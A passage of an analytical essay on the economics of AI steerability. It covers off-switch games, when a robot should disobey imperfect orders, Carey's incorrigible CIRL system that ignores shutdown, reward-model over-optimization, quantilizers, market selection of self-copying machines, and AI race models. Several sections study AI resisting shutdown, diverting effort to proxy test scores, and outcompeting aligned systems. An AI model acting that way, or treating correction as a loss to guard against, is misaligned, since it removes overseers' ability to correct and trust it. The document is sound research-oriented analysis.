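| 1% | 9.70 | 9.90 | 9.40 | 7.88 |

With a 5% error rate, her advantage vanishes once the risk falls to about 2.6%. Below that, blocking good deals loses more than stopping bad ones saves. If more than about 90% of such deals are bad, the system should drop them without asking her, because her review would mostly add occasional wrong approvals.

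### Where the crossover point falls

Solving the inequality for p gives the risk at which review stops paying:

$$p^* = \frac{10e + c}{20 - 10e}$$

A system reaches the crossover point when its true risk falls to p\*. Better systems should make fewer bad deals, but capability can also change the owner's error rate and the size of the loss.

Suppose the risk starts at 30% and halves with each new version of the system. If her error rate stays at 5%, review becomes unprofitable at the fourth new version. If the deals also become harder to understand and her error rate doubles each time, review becomes unprofitable at the second. If her error rate stays at 5% and the possible loss doubles each time, because the chain trusts the system with larger orders, review always remains profitable. A prediction that human correction will become unprofitable therefore depends on assumptions about stakes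 as well as skill.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues replace the crude assumption of a constant error rate with a model of a person who errs less often when more is at stake. She lets an action go ahead with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where U is the action's value to her and a larger β makes her decisions more random. If β is 5, she wrongly blocks a gain of 10 about 12% of the time but wrongly allows a loss of 20 only about 2% of the time. This makes her more useful against rare, large losses, provided she can tell that the stakes are high.

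If the system's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting in their model is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,E[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\Pr(C)$$

Here π′(U) measures how sharply her chance of approving rises as the action gets better, and Pr(C) is the chance that she overrules the system's best guess. The first term is the value of her knowledge, which matters more when the system is unsure. The second is how much value her interventions would lose if they were random. Their example of a case where the second term is larger is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear, and the toddler has little idea when to press a red button.

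A system that is certain of U has no reason to wait for anyone who might err. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves this in a related model by showing that waiting then gives a weighted average of the better and worse outcomes, which can't exceed the better one. Designers could make a system more willing to wait by making it less certain, but *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that a very uncertain system asks too often to be useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated this loss of value for a system sold to customers with varying preferences. The system was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the evidence. More uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less valuable, especially when it had many actions to choose from.

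They conclude that systems built to allow themselves to be turned off will probably be able to generate less value. This is evidence for a positive alignment tax, but the tax comes from one way of getting the system to wait. The bakery could instead have its bank hold large payments until the manager approves them, which could leave the system's beliefs as accurate as before.

### Obeying imperfect people

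An owner who gives orders, instead of only approving or stopping plans, may limit the system to her own level of skill. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that follows every order with one that infers what the person wants from the orders and acts on that estimate. The paper proves that with a correct model of her preferences, the best robot of the second kind never does worse on average than the obedient one, and does better unless she always gives the best order. The worse her orders are, the more this robot eventually gains by disobeying, but it also learns more slowly because bad orders are poor evidence of what she wants.

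This result favours autonomy, but it depends on what the robot's model includes. In simulations, a robot whose model left out things the person cared about could do worse than an obedient one. Suppose the bakery's manager refuses the cheapest mill because it treats its drivers badly. A system whose model includes only price, quality and delivery would treat her refusal as a mistake and order from the mill anyway. Adding irrelevant features to the model did much less harm. They made the robot more obedient, but it still gained from its autonomy.

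Milli and colleagues also tested a trial period, in which the robot obeys its first ten orders while checking whether its method of learning would have led it to follow them. If it often would not have, its model is probably missing something, and the robot keeps obeying. This version did better than the ordinary one when the model lacked features and equally well when it lacked none. They advise aiming for systems that eventually decide when to follow orders, and erring on the side of obedience until then. An owner could apply this by granting autonomy task by task as the system's record improves.

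### What the person doesn't know

A manager may know exactly what she wants and still lack facts that the system has. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give an example in which an assistant has some code for deleting files. The user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant knows whether the code suits the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely, with these payoffs for running the code:

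| Her system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, she should approve only on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. The pair do better if the assistant runs old code at once and asks only about new code, because old code does little harm on the wrong machine. This raises the average payoff by 0.75, to 1.75, even though she is perfectly rational and the model deducts nothing for her time.

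But if the assistant could tell her which code it has, she would run it only on the right machine and the average would rise to 2. Clear reporting can therefore make a steerable system more valuable than an autonomous one. Partial reporting is less straightforward. Garber and colleagues prove that giving the person more information, or allowing limited messages between the two, can sometimes make it best for the assistant to defer less. The assistant can always defer if she knows everything it knows, and never needs to if it knows everything she knows. More capable systems are likely to move towards the second case unless their reporting improves too.

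### The true risk and the system's estimate

The p in the bakery example has to be the real chance of a bad outcome, including the chance that the system has the wrong goal, which the system's own estimate may leave out. Suppose the system estimates the risk at 0.5% when it is really 10%, and the manager errs 5% of the time. The system would calculate that waiting costs the chain about 0.4 per deal, when waiting would actually gain 1.45, so a system that decides for itself when to ask would skip the review where it was most needed.

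*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) works through a more extreme version. (CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system learns a person's goals from her behaviour.) In Carey's game, 10% of systems have a sign error in their goal that they don't account for. In half of those cases, or 5% of the total, the error leads to a loss of 50, which lowers the average result by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the owner loses money on average whatever she orders. An off switch doesn't help, because the faulty system calculates that it should ignore her.

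Carey then hard-codes the system to obey a shutdown order regardless of what it calculates. The owner can now earn 1 from a working system and 0 from a faulty one, which averages 0.9. But the gain disappears if the system can find a way to avoid the switch. Giving it a large reward for shutting down doesn't work, because a working system would then shut down too and produce nothing.

The case for investing in steerability is therefore strongest when the mechanism does not depend on the system's judgment. A learned willingness to defer requires many more conditions to hold. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a CIRL-type system will shut down when it should, but the proof assumes, among other things, that the person never requests an unnecessary shutdown and that the system knows what she has observed.

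All these games assume that the system's intended goal matches the person's interests. They show when correction benefits her, and they include harm to the bakery's customers only if she gives it weight. Measuring how often people misjudge real AI decisions requires experiments.

### Paying for what can be measured

The off-switch game also assumes that someone can recognise a good outcome. But an owner can often measure only part of what she wants, and economists have studied what happens when she rewards that part.

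Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked why so many employers pay a fixed wage even when they could pay by results. They answered that most jobs involve several tasks, some hard to measure. If a school pays teachers by their students' test scores, teachers may spend less time on curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't cover.

In their model of home remodelling, a contractor divides his attention between finishing on time, which the homeowner can measure, and care and helpful advice, which she can't. On a fixed wage, he is willing to do a certain amount of work and will divide it as she wishes, because he has no preference himself. Any bonus for speed, however small, moves all his attention to speed. Since the model treats a job done without care as worthless, the best bonus is zero.

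This extreme result depends on the two activities competing for the same attention. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that a stronger bonus is worthwhile if the activities support each other, as when practising basic arithmetic also helps students reason. So a proxy is a safer target when pursuing it also improves what the owner can't measure. Cost per loaf is a poor target because cheap flour lowers both the cost and the quality.

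They also show that an employer can restrict what employees do instead of rewarding them for the right things, and that restrictions make most sense where performance is hardest to measure. Some evidence from real firms fits this account. Electronics companies tended to employ their own salespeople, rather than use independent agents, where they had trouble measuring individual performance. Fast-food franchisees kept at least 90% of their sales revenue, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically received no explicit bonus for sales or profit. These firms accepted weaker incentives in their own interest. In *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) describes his career as a move from narrow models of pay towards a broader view of how firms direct people with several tasks.

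An AI system's objective directs its effort much as a bonus directs an employee's. An unbounded purchasing system resembles an employee whose entire income depends on cost per loaf. Unlike an employee, it may be able to attend to more things at once by running more copies of itself, but it still has to divide the bakery's money, suppliers and oven time between what it measures and what it doesn't.

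### When harder optimization lowers the return

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, found conditions under which optimizing an incomplete goal must eventually do more harm than good. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, but the system's goal includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so improving one attribute eventually means giving up another. If large enough changes in any direction are impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough, a system that keeps optimizing a fixed goal will leave the person worse off than before it started. This happens whichever attributes the goal includes and however the system optimizes it.

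Their example is a service that recommends content. Its designer values the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of these four numbers can't total more than 100. The system's goal includes only revenue and engagement.

Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. As the system shifts resources towards its goal, its own score rises throughout. The total first rises to 20, when all four are at 5, then falls to about 14, when revenue and engagement have reached 7.1 each and the other two are at zero.

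Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell studied two remedies that closely match bounded and steerable systems. In the first, the system must leave the unmentioned attributes as they are. Any gains are then real but may be small. In this example there would be none, because diversity and well-being already use nearly all the resources, and the total would stay at 16. In the second, a person updates the goal at regular intervals. She could let the system raise revenue and engagement until all four attributes reach 5 and then stop it, for a total of 20. When the two remedies are combined, the process converges on the best possible outcome.

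The second remedy works only if the system doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for the owner to react. A system that might waste resources could ruin an attribute she didn't mention for almost no gain, so the only guaranteed way to avoid a loss is to switch it off immediately. She also has to know what she values and see what has changed, which is hard for something like a community's well-being.

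In this model, the owner herself may or may not lose. If a platform cared only about revenue and engagement, its private return would keep rising as optimization continued, while its users lost diversity and well-being. Over-optimization gives an owner reason to limit a system only if the neglected attributes matter to her, either directly or because neglecting them drives away customers or leads to lawsuits or repairs.

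### The rise and fall of true reward

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI measured this kind of over-optimization in language models. Developers often train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then train a language model to score well on it. Collecting enough human judgments to track the result would have been expensive, so the researchers used a large reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the true, or "gold", reward. They then trained smaller reward models on its preferences as proxies.

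They optimized against each proxy by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. With both methods, the gold reward first rose and then fell as optimization continued. If d measures how far the model's answers have moved from where they began (the square root of a quantity called the KL divergence), the gold reward R followed these curves:

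$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β, and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the gain falls to zero at about 2.7 times the peak distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using up to 1,000 answers per question, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

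Larger proxies and more preference data raised the gold reward. A larger language model gained less from optimization but over-optimized no more than a smaller one, and its gold reward peaked at almost the same distance. The simple kinds of random proxy noise analysed could not explain the fall in gold reward after the peak, because they would make the true gain smaller than the proxy predicts but should still let it keep growing. The proxies must have been wrong in ways that optimization could exploit.

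An owner facing these curves would do best to stop optimising at the peak. Gao and colleagues could see the peak because they had the gold reward, which an ordinary owner lacks. They also tried a common safeguard, penalising the model for moving away from its starting point, and found that it worked like stopping early. The penalty did not increase the gold reward at a given distance from that point, although they warned that this result might depend on their settings.

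*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model, with GPT-4 judging quality. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but found no explicit law for its effect. An owner would need such a law to decide how much to spend on better data.

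The 2022 experiments show that more optimization can lower the true return even when the system's permissions stay the same. They used GPT-3 models and a reward that wasn't tied to money, so they can't show at what level of optimization a business's return would peak. With a better proxy, the peak comes at a higher level, and an owner with a very good proxy may have little reason to limit optimization.

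### Quantilizers: stopping short of the best plan

An owner who can't see the peak can still limit how hard the system searches. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists this as one way to reduce the risk from a badly specified goal. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a precise version in 2015, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. Her quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, ranks them by expected score and picks at random from the top fraction q.

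This puts a ceiling on hidden costs. Restricting the choice to the top fraction q makes any action at most 1/q times as likely as before, so

$$E_{\text{quantilizer}}[\text{hidden cost}] \le \frac{1}{q}\,E_{\text{base}}[\text{hidden cost}]$$

Suppose the bakery's managers might propose any of 1,000 purchasing plans, all equally likely, with visible savings spread evenly from $1,000 to $1 million. One unknown plan would also cause a hidden loss of $20 million. With q = 0.01, the system picks at random from the ten plans with the highest visible savings. These save $995,500 on average, only $4,500 less than the top plan. The system has at most a one in ten chance of choosing the harmful plan, whereas a system that always took the top plan would be certain to choose the harmful one if it ranked first.

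| How the system chooses (thousands of dollars) | Average visible saving | Largest expected hidden cost | Guaranteed net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any plan at random (q = 1) | 500.5 | 20 | 480.5 |
| Top 200 plans (q = 0.2) | 900.5 | 100 | 800.5 |
| Top 10 plans (q = 0.01) | 995.5 | 2,000 | −1,004.5 |
| Top plan only | 1,000 | 20,000 | −19,000 |

The last column shows the worst case, in which the harmful plan is among those the system might choose. In that case, q = 0.01 is far too low, and choosing among the top 200 plans gives the best guarantee. If the harmful plan ranks in the bottom half, as it well might, every rule except the fully random one avoids it, and choosing the top plan works best.

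Safety costs little here because the best plans save nearly the same amount. If the top plan saved $5 million and the rest stayed the same, the q = 0.01 quantilizer would save about $1.4 million on average, 72% less than a maximizer. People who expect unbounded systems to outcompete bounded ones are often thinking of exceptional plans like this, such as the idea behind a billion-dollar company. A quantilizer will rarely choose such a plan, and never will if the base distribution doesn't include it.

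The LessWrong post *when to use quantilization* explains that if hidden effects can only be harmful and could be very large, no rule with the same freedom to depart from the base distribution gives a better guarantee than quantilization. If the possible harm is small and hidden benefits might be large, the owner may do better with plain optimization. If both harm and benefit could be unlimited, only copying the base distribution gives any guarantee. The post does not settle whether useful real-world tasks meet the conditions for quantilizing.

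MIRI adds that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. The bound weakens quickly when a system quantilizes each choice separately. With q = 0.01, a harmful sequence of two choices can be 10,000 times as likely as under the base distribution. A purchasing system makes thousands of choices, so its owner would have to quantilize whole plans or accept a much weaker guarantee.

The bound also doesn't protect the chain from competitors. A rival that always takes the top plan saves $99,500 more per decision than a chain choosing among the top 200, as long as the rival's plans turn out to be harmless.

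## Economic theory: whether competition favours maximizers

A chain that settles for one of the top 200 plans falls behind a rival that always takes the best one, and economists have long argued that such rivals end up with the market. Armen Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, compared competition to natural selection, arguing that the market rewards any firm that makes a profit, whether through good planning or luck. Milton Friedman (1953), in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, went further and argued that the firms that last behave as if they maximized their returns, whatever their managers think they are doing, because the others run out of money. If he is right, any limit that lowers returns will disappear as the firms that keep it fail.

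Alchian's version is weaker, since a firm can survive on some profit without making the largest possible one. When returns are risky, maximizing average profit can also require very different decisions from maximizing the chance of staying in business.

### How much to bet

Suppose a gambler has a 60% chance of doubling her stake each round and otherwise loses it. The more she stakes, the higher her expected wealth. If she stakes everything every time, her expected wealth grows by 20% a round and reaches 6.2 times her starting money after ten rounds. But a single loss bankrupts her, and her chance of winning all ten rounds is 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6%. Her expected wealth is high only because winning all ten would leave her with 1,024 times her starting money.

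John Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, worked out which stake makes wealth grow fastest in the long run. If she stakes a fraction f of her money each time, her long-run growth rate is

$$g(f) = 0.6\ln(1+f) + 0.4\ln(1-f)$$

This is highest at f = 0.2, where her money grows by about 2% a round.

| Share staked | Growth of expected wealth per round | Long-run growth per round | Median wealth after 100 rounds (start = 1) |
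|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 1.5% | 4.5 |
| 20% | 4% | 2.0% | 7.5 |
| 40% | 8% | −0.2% | 0.8 |
| 50% | 10% | −3.3% | 0.03 |
| 100% | 20% | Ruin | 0 |

A system that maximizes expected wealth would choose the bottom row, so Kelly's result is a counterexample to the idea that whoever maximizes expected returns must win.

The reckless strategy can still do well in a large population. If 1,000 gamblers each stake everything on separate games, about six survive ten rounds, and together they hold about 6,200 times one gambler's starting money. A thousand gamblers who each stake 20% of their money every round would together hold only about 1,480 times that starting amount. If the winners divide their money among new gamblers who also play separate games, the group's combined money keeps growing by 20% a round. The strategy dies out if nobody replaces the losers, or if everyone bets on the same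 game. The success of AI systems that take the same risks therefore depends heavily on whether they fail one at a time or all together.

### Dividends, patience and accurate beliefs

Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, found a similar problem for firms. In their model, a firm has uncertain earnings and a cash reserve, and it fails when the reserve runs out. A firm that maximizes the expected value of its dividends, counting early dividends for more than late ones, lets its reserve grow only to a certain level and pays out the rest. A run of bad years will eventually exhaust any limited reserve, so this firm is certain to fail. Firms that pay out less and let their reserves keep growing have some chance of lasting forever.

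For example, take a firm that earns $1 million a year on average, with a standard deviation of $2 million, and has $4 million in reserve. If it pays out everything above $4 million, it lasts about nine years on average. If it pays out only a steady $500,000 a year, it has a 63% chance of never failing. Among firms founded at the same time, nearly all the long-run survivors will be ones that did not maximize dividends. But this may take a long time, since a firm that caps its reserve at $8 million lasts about a century on average, longer than most investors care about.

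Lawrence Blume and David Easley showed how much such results depend on the details of the market. In *Evolution and Market Behavior* (1992), they studied traders who all save the same share of their wealth. A trader with accurate beliefs who bets as Kelly advised eventually dominates, but one with equally accurate beliefs and a different attitude to risk can lose to someone whose beliefs are wrong. In *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (2006), they let traders choose how much to save. If traders can insure against every risk, their attitudes to risk don't affect who survives, and the market favours patience and accurate beliefs. If some risks are uninsurable, even traders with accurate beliefs may lose out.

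*Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (2002) tests Friedman's claim about firms directly. In its model, the claim holds when firms can grow only by reinvesting their own profits, but it may fail once firms can raise money from investors. Friedman's argument is harder to apply to AI developers because they depend heavily on outside investors and because nobody can fully insure against the worst accidents their systems might cause.

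All this favours caution about ruin, which a system can have without being steerable. A far-sighted unbounded optimizer can also stake 20% and keep a large reserve. It might even treat being switched off as a form of ruin and guard against it. An owner's power to correct the system adds to its growth only if her corrections improve its bets, as in the off-switch game. Suppose the system believes it has a 60% chance of winning when the true chance is 50%. Staking 20% then loses about 2% a round, and an owner who notices the error can prevent further losses by stopping the betting. If the system's beliefs are already more accurate than hers, market selection does not favour deferring to her.

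### Copies that fail together

*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) studies a lineage, or population of copies of an AI model, in which each copy can either pursue its task or follow a rule of conduct. All copies in a generation face the same environment, which rewards the task in 80% of generations and good conduct in the other 20%. Copies that made the rewarded choice reproduce, and the others disappear.

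A copy that always pursues the task succeeds 80% of the time, which is the best any single copy can do. But if every copy does this, the lineage dies out the first time the environment rewards following the rule, so its chance of lasting ten generations is about 11%. The lineage grows fastest if 80% of its copies pursue the task and 20% follow the rule, even though each copy then succeeds only 68% of the time.

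Brennan and colleagues also find that a test environment that rewards only finished tasks favours the lineage that later fails. A company that picks models by their scores in such tests may select for behaviour that ruins it in the market. Their result depends on mistakes being fatal and hitting every copy at once. If losses are milder or hit copies separately, the best mixture changes.

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, ask when selection would favour systems that help people. An aligned system in their model spends a fraction c of its resources on a service to people, while a self-directed one spends everything on making more copies of itself. People can give a system extra resources worth a fraction B of what it normally earns. They reward aligned systems with probability s and self-directed ones with probability 1 − s. The difference between these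 probabilities, r = 2s − 1, measures how well people direct their rewards. Selection favours full alignment whenever

$$rB \ge c$$

Suppose the service uses 10% of an aligned system's resources and the reward adds 15%. If people correctly distinguish aligned systems from self-directed ones 90% of the time, aligned systems gain an average advantage of 12% from rewards, which is more than the service uses. At 80% accuracy the advantage falls to 9%, so aligned systems fall behind in ordinary times. If people reward both kinds equally, selection never favours alignment, however much it benefits people, because the self-directed systems share in whatever benefits come back.

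Alignment that loses money in ordinary times can still survive as insurance. Occasionally a shock, such as a fault in the model's weights or the loss of a data centre, disables every copy in a lineage, and people are more likely to restore the aligned ones. If p is the chance of a shock and people offer only this help and no ordinary rewards, the share of aligned behaviour that grows fastest is

$$f^* = \frac{p}{c} - \frac{(1-p)(1-s)}{r} - \frac{(1-p)\,h_A/h_H}{r}$$

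with values below 0 counting as 0 and values above 1 as 1. Here h_A is the lineage's ability to restore itself and h_H is people's ability to restore it. The first term is the value of the insurance. The second allows for help that goes to self-directed systems by mistake, and the third for systems that need less help.

With a 2% chance of a shock and a 10% cost, perfect targeting produces only 20% aligned behaviour. The share falls to about 15% at 95% accuracy and to zero below roughly 86%. It is also zero, at any accuracy, once the lineage can restore itself about a fifth as well as people can.

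These conditions may not last. Lo and Zhao show that if a lineage can invest in restoring itself, and this protects it with fewer resources than helping people does, selection switches abruptly from favouring help to favouring self-restoration. A growing AI population can also spread people's help too thinly to matter. People may also stop telling the systems apart, because whoever does so bears the effort while everyone shares the benefits. Punishing bad systems isn't a simple substitute, because when people judge imperfectly, heavy penalties can favour systems that only appear to comply.

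Alignment in this model means providing a service, and a system could do that without accepting correction. But the result suggests that bounded systems can compete only if buyers can recognise them and control something that the systems, or the firms selling them, cannot easily get elsewhere. The second condition mostly holds today because firms that sell AI depend on customers for revenue, though a system that earned its own money would weaken it.

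### Software that copies itself

Markets can fail to remove a harmful system even when buyers have good information about it. In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, Ely and Szentes (2024) imagine an economy in which machines produce both consumer goods and new machines that run the same software. Under the efficient software, each machine builds one replacement and devotes the rest of its production to consumer goods. Software that builds more copies leaves fewer goods for people. Firms decide how much electricity each machine gets, but nobody can rewrite the software.

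If buyers can see exactly what software a machine runs, the market eliminates machines that build too many copies of themselves, because their price falls and firms give them less electricity. If buyers can't see the software at all, every machine gets the same electricity, and those that build more copies of themselves spread. The only stable outcome in that case is an economy in which machines build only machines and people consume nothing.

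Ely and Szentes prove that if the signal of each machine's output contains any noise, however little, the only stable outcome is again zero consumption. This is because a smaller deviation gives the software less of an advantage, but its detectability falls much faster. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose software that builds a fraction δ too many copies grows faster by δ but loses 10δ² through lower prices. A 20% deviation loses more than it gains (40% against 20%), so the market removes it. A 1% deviation gains 1% and loses only 0.1%, so it spreads, and another small deviation can then start from the new baseline.

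This resembles plex's worry about owners who loosen limits one harmless-looking step at a time. However, the model's firms can switch a machine off but can't correct it, and correction is an important part of steerability. A real developer can discard the altered version and reinstall the original, which would interrupt the accumulation of small changes if done often enough. *The Selfish Machine* objects more broadly that even a ruthless market need not produce selfish AI systems, because people with foresight choose which ones to keep, much as breeders choose docile animals. That objection weakens as AI systems take over designing and choosing their successors.

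*Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) examines whether AI agents could keep one another aligned without any human control. In the model, each agent grows either barley or hops and must trade to make beer. It then decides how much beer to give to people and how much to use to expand its farm. Agents that give nothing away expand faster, so unconditional generosity dies out.

An agent can instead refuse to trade with anyone who doesn't share, which deprives selfish agents of beer. This fails too, because agents that share but don't enforce the rule can spread among the enforcers, and selfish agents can then exploit these non-enforcers. Agents can prevent this with a stricter rule, under which they also refuse to trade with anyone who lacks the same rule. In a very large population, agents with this stricter rule can defeat any small group of newcomers.

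But the enforcers still give away part of their beer, which hurts them when they are in the minority. If they give away half, they outgrow selfish agents only when selfish agents make up less than a third of the population. Chassang shows that with repeated rare mutations between the two types, a population of 20 would spend only about two millionths of its time under the enforcers' rule. He proposes more pragmatic enforcers that share and exclude others only when they are a large enough majority, at least two thirds in this example. The population then spends at least half its time in the long run with everyone sharing. In his simulations with language-model agents, this rule kept agents sharing for longer than the alternatives, though sharing still declined.

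This model makes the strong assumption that agents can see one another's rules, but it still gives some support to the idea that bounded systems could gain from dealing with firms that check the systems' limits. However, if unbounded agents become common enough to trade with one another, firms that refuse to deal with them mostly hurt themselves.

### How prices discipline an agent

In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, Gabor Pinter (2026), an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, asks whether ordinary prices can restrain an agent that already has the wrong goal. He leaves natural selection aside. In his example, a software company's AI agent can use its computing capacity to write software that customers want, or to get high marks in performance tests without writing good software. The owner cares only about profit, but the agent also values its test score,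 which is a proxy. The owner knows this but can't enforce how the agent uses its capacity.

If the agent has capacity A and diverts b of it to the proxy, it chooses b to maximize

$$m\,\Pi(A-b) + \psi\ln\!\left(1+\frac{b}{b_0}\right)$$

Here Π is the firm's profit, m is the fraction of profit the firm can expect to keep after possible disasters, and ψ is the weight the agent puts on the proxy. The constant b₀ determines how quickly the proxy's appeal declines as the agent diverts more capacity. The agent diverts capacity until one more unit is worth as much in profit as in test score. If ψ is small enough, the agent may divert nothing, so an agent can have the wrong goal and still do only useful work.

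Wages limit how much capacity agents divert. When agents across the economy divert more, firms have less useful AI to combine with their workers, so they want to hire fewer people. The supply of workers is fixed, so wages fall. Cheaper labour makes the remaining useful AI more profitable, which gives agents a reason to return some capacity to productive work. In one of Pinter's examples, halving the useful capacity raises the value of the next unit by about 74%.

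Shared risk weakens this restraint. Pinter assumes that each unit of diverted capacity raises the chance of a disaster that destroys part of every firm's output. A disaster reduces the value of the firm's profit but not of the agent's test score. So when agents expect a lot of diversion, they expect profits to be worth less, which makes diverting capacity more attractive. This feedback would disappear if the test score lost value in a disaster at the same rate as profits.

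The same economy can settle in two very different states, depending on expectations. The figures below come from an example in which a disaster destroys 99% of output.

| | Low diversion | High diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity diverted | 3% | 87% |
| Output before any disaster, compared with no diversion | 99% | 66% |
| Chance of a disaster | 14% | 99% |
| Value of one more unit of useful work, before disaster risk | 0.20 | 1.05 |
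| The same value after disaster risk | 0.18 | 0.02 |

In the high-diversion state, scarcity makes useful work about five times as valuable as in the other state, so price discipline is strong. But the firm can expect to keep so little of its profit that the agent has almost no reason to earn any. A third equilibrium, with 35% of capacity diverted, is unstable, so small errors in agents' expectations would move the economy away from it.

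Owners also tend to install too much AI in this one-sector economy. Each owner allows for what her own agent will divert, but takes wages and the risk of disaster as given. When all firms expand, wages rise, useful work becomes less rewarding and agents divert more. This lowers output and makes a disaster more likely. In one of Pinter's examples, each firm installs 1 unit of capacity when 0.86 would be best for society. The owners judge their private return correctly, but most of the harm falls on others.

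The result can reverse when there are two sectors. If makers of electronic devices expand, software becomes relatively scarce and its price rises, which draws software agents back to useful work. Total diversion may then fall, and owners in the device sector may be investing too little. A general tax on AI capacity could therefore harm some sectors.

The model's clearest lesson about steerability is that owners do not necessarily buy too little verification. Pinter lets owners pay for checks, such as hidden tests, that reduce the agent's interest in the proxy. They have a private reason to do so, since an agent that diverts less earns more profit. But when all firms verify more, they produce more and wages rise, so each gains less than it expected. Without shared risk, society would do better with slightly less verification. With shared risk, verification also prevents disasters, so owners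 may buy too much or too little.

If owners have divided their spending between AI capacity and verification as they would choose for themselves, moving a little money from capacity to verification raises welfare. Better control makes up for the smaller capacity, so useful output stays about the same while diversion and the risk of disaster fall. This suggests that markets can support some spending on steerability without help, but that firms will spend too much on capacity relative to control.

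Nobody has measured how much real agents care about their proxies. Pinter asked four AI models for plausible values and collected twelve sets of estimates. The central estimates each lead to a single equilibrium, with 1% to 7% of capacity diverted and a 0.1% to 1.3% chance of a disaster in a year. In two of the more pessimistic scenarios, that chance is 68% and 83%. Because these estimates are guesses by language models, they are more useful for identifying which parameters matter than for determining their values.

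### Races in which safety slows firms down

The problem in these models is an agent's divided attention, but races add another, because firms that want a safe system may still skimp on safety to reach the market first. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. When the same resources are divided among more firms, each firm puts a larger share into speed, which raises the risk of catastrophe. Once there are enough firms, they keep racing even though they expect a loss on average. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a firm that drops out would still suffer from a catastrophe, so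 it may as well stay in and hope to win.

In a simpler example than theirs, a firm's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending on speed. The chance of disaster equals the fraction of the winner's resources that it spent on speed. The winner gains 100 if there is no disaster. If there is one, every firm loses 100, including any that dropped out. If each firm chooses its best response to the others, the results are as follows.

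| Firms in the race | Share spent on speed | Chance of disaster | Average result per firm | Result for a firm that drops out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 20% | +20 | 0 |
| 3 | 25% | 25% | 0 | −20 |
| 5 | 29% | 29% | −14 | −27 |

With five firms, each loses by racing but would lose more by leaving while the others continued. All five would be better off if they agreed to slow down, which may be why some developers ask for rules that would bind them too.

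Fear of disaster restrains these firms. If a disaster did them no harm, the five would put 44% of their resources into speed instead of 29%. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches a bleaker conclusion about two rivals deciding when to deploy. Each expects to suffer the same loss whoever deploys, so the loss doesn't affect the decision, however large it is. The results differ because only the five firms believe that their own care changes the risk. The paper finds that making a firm privately liable for twice the loss would restore its reason to wait, and that sharing the winner's prize could do the same.

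The trade-off also depends on how the cost of safety grows. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* summarises a model by quevivasbien, Robert Trager and Nicholas Emery-Xu in which firms split their spending between performance, which helps them beat competitors, and safety, which reduces the chance of disaster. For identical firms, cheaper computing power makes systems safer only if an equal increase in spending on both raises safety faster than performance. If advanced systems are much harder to make safe, cheaper computing power makes systems less safe.

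Close competition is dangerous in this model too. A firm with an overwhelming lead can afford to spend more on safety, but a small lead can be worse than none, because rivals may give up safety to catch up. Helping a careful firm can therefore backfire if its rivals respond by taking more risks. quevivasbien thinks conditional help is more promising, such as a discount on computing power for firms that pass a safety audit.

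Such race models assume that safety spending does nothing to attract customers. This assumption makes the alignment tax positive, so the models can show how competition affects a costly safeguard but not whether the safeguard is costly. If customers pay more for a system that stays within its limits, some safety spending also improves performance, and a firm that cuts that spending falls behind.

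## Growth models: output under assistive and autonomous AI

Growth models estimate how much a whole economy would gain by letting AI systems work on their own, whereas race models describe what competing firms will do. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a study for RAND, compares two imaginary economies from 2025 to 2045. In Tool World, AI only helps people with their work, while in Agent World, AI systems can do whole jobs themselves, including research, and can multiply. The study quantifies Gwern's argument that agents outperform tools.

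### How the two economies work

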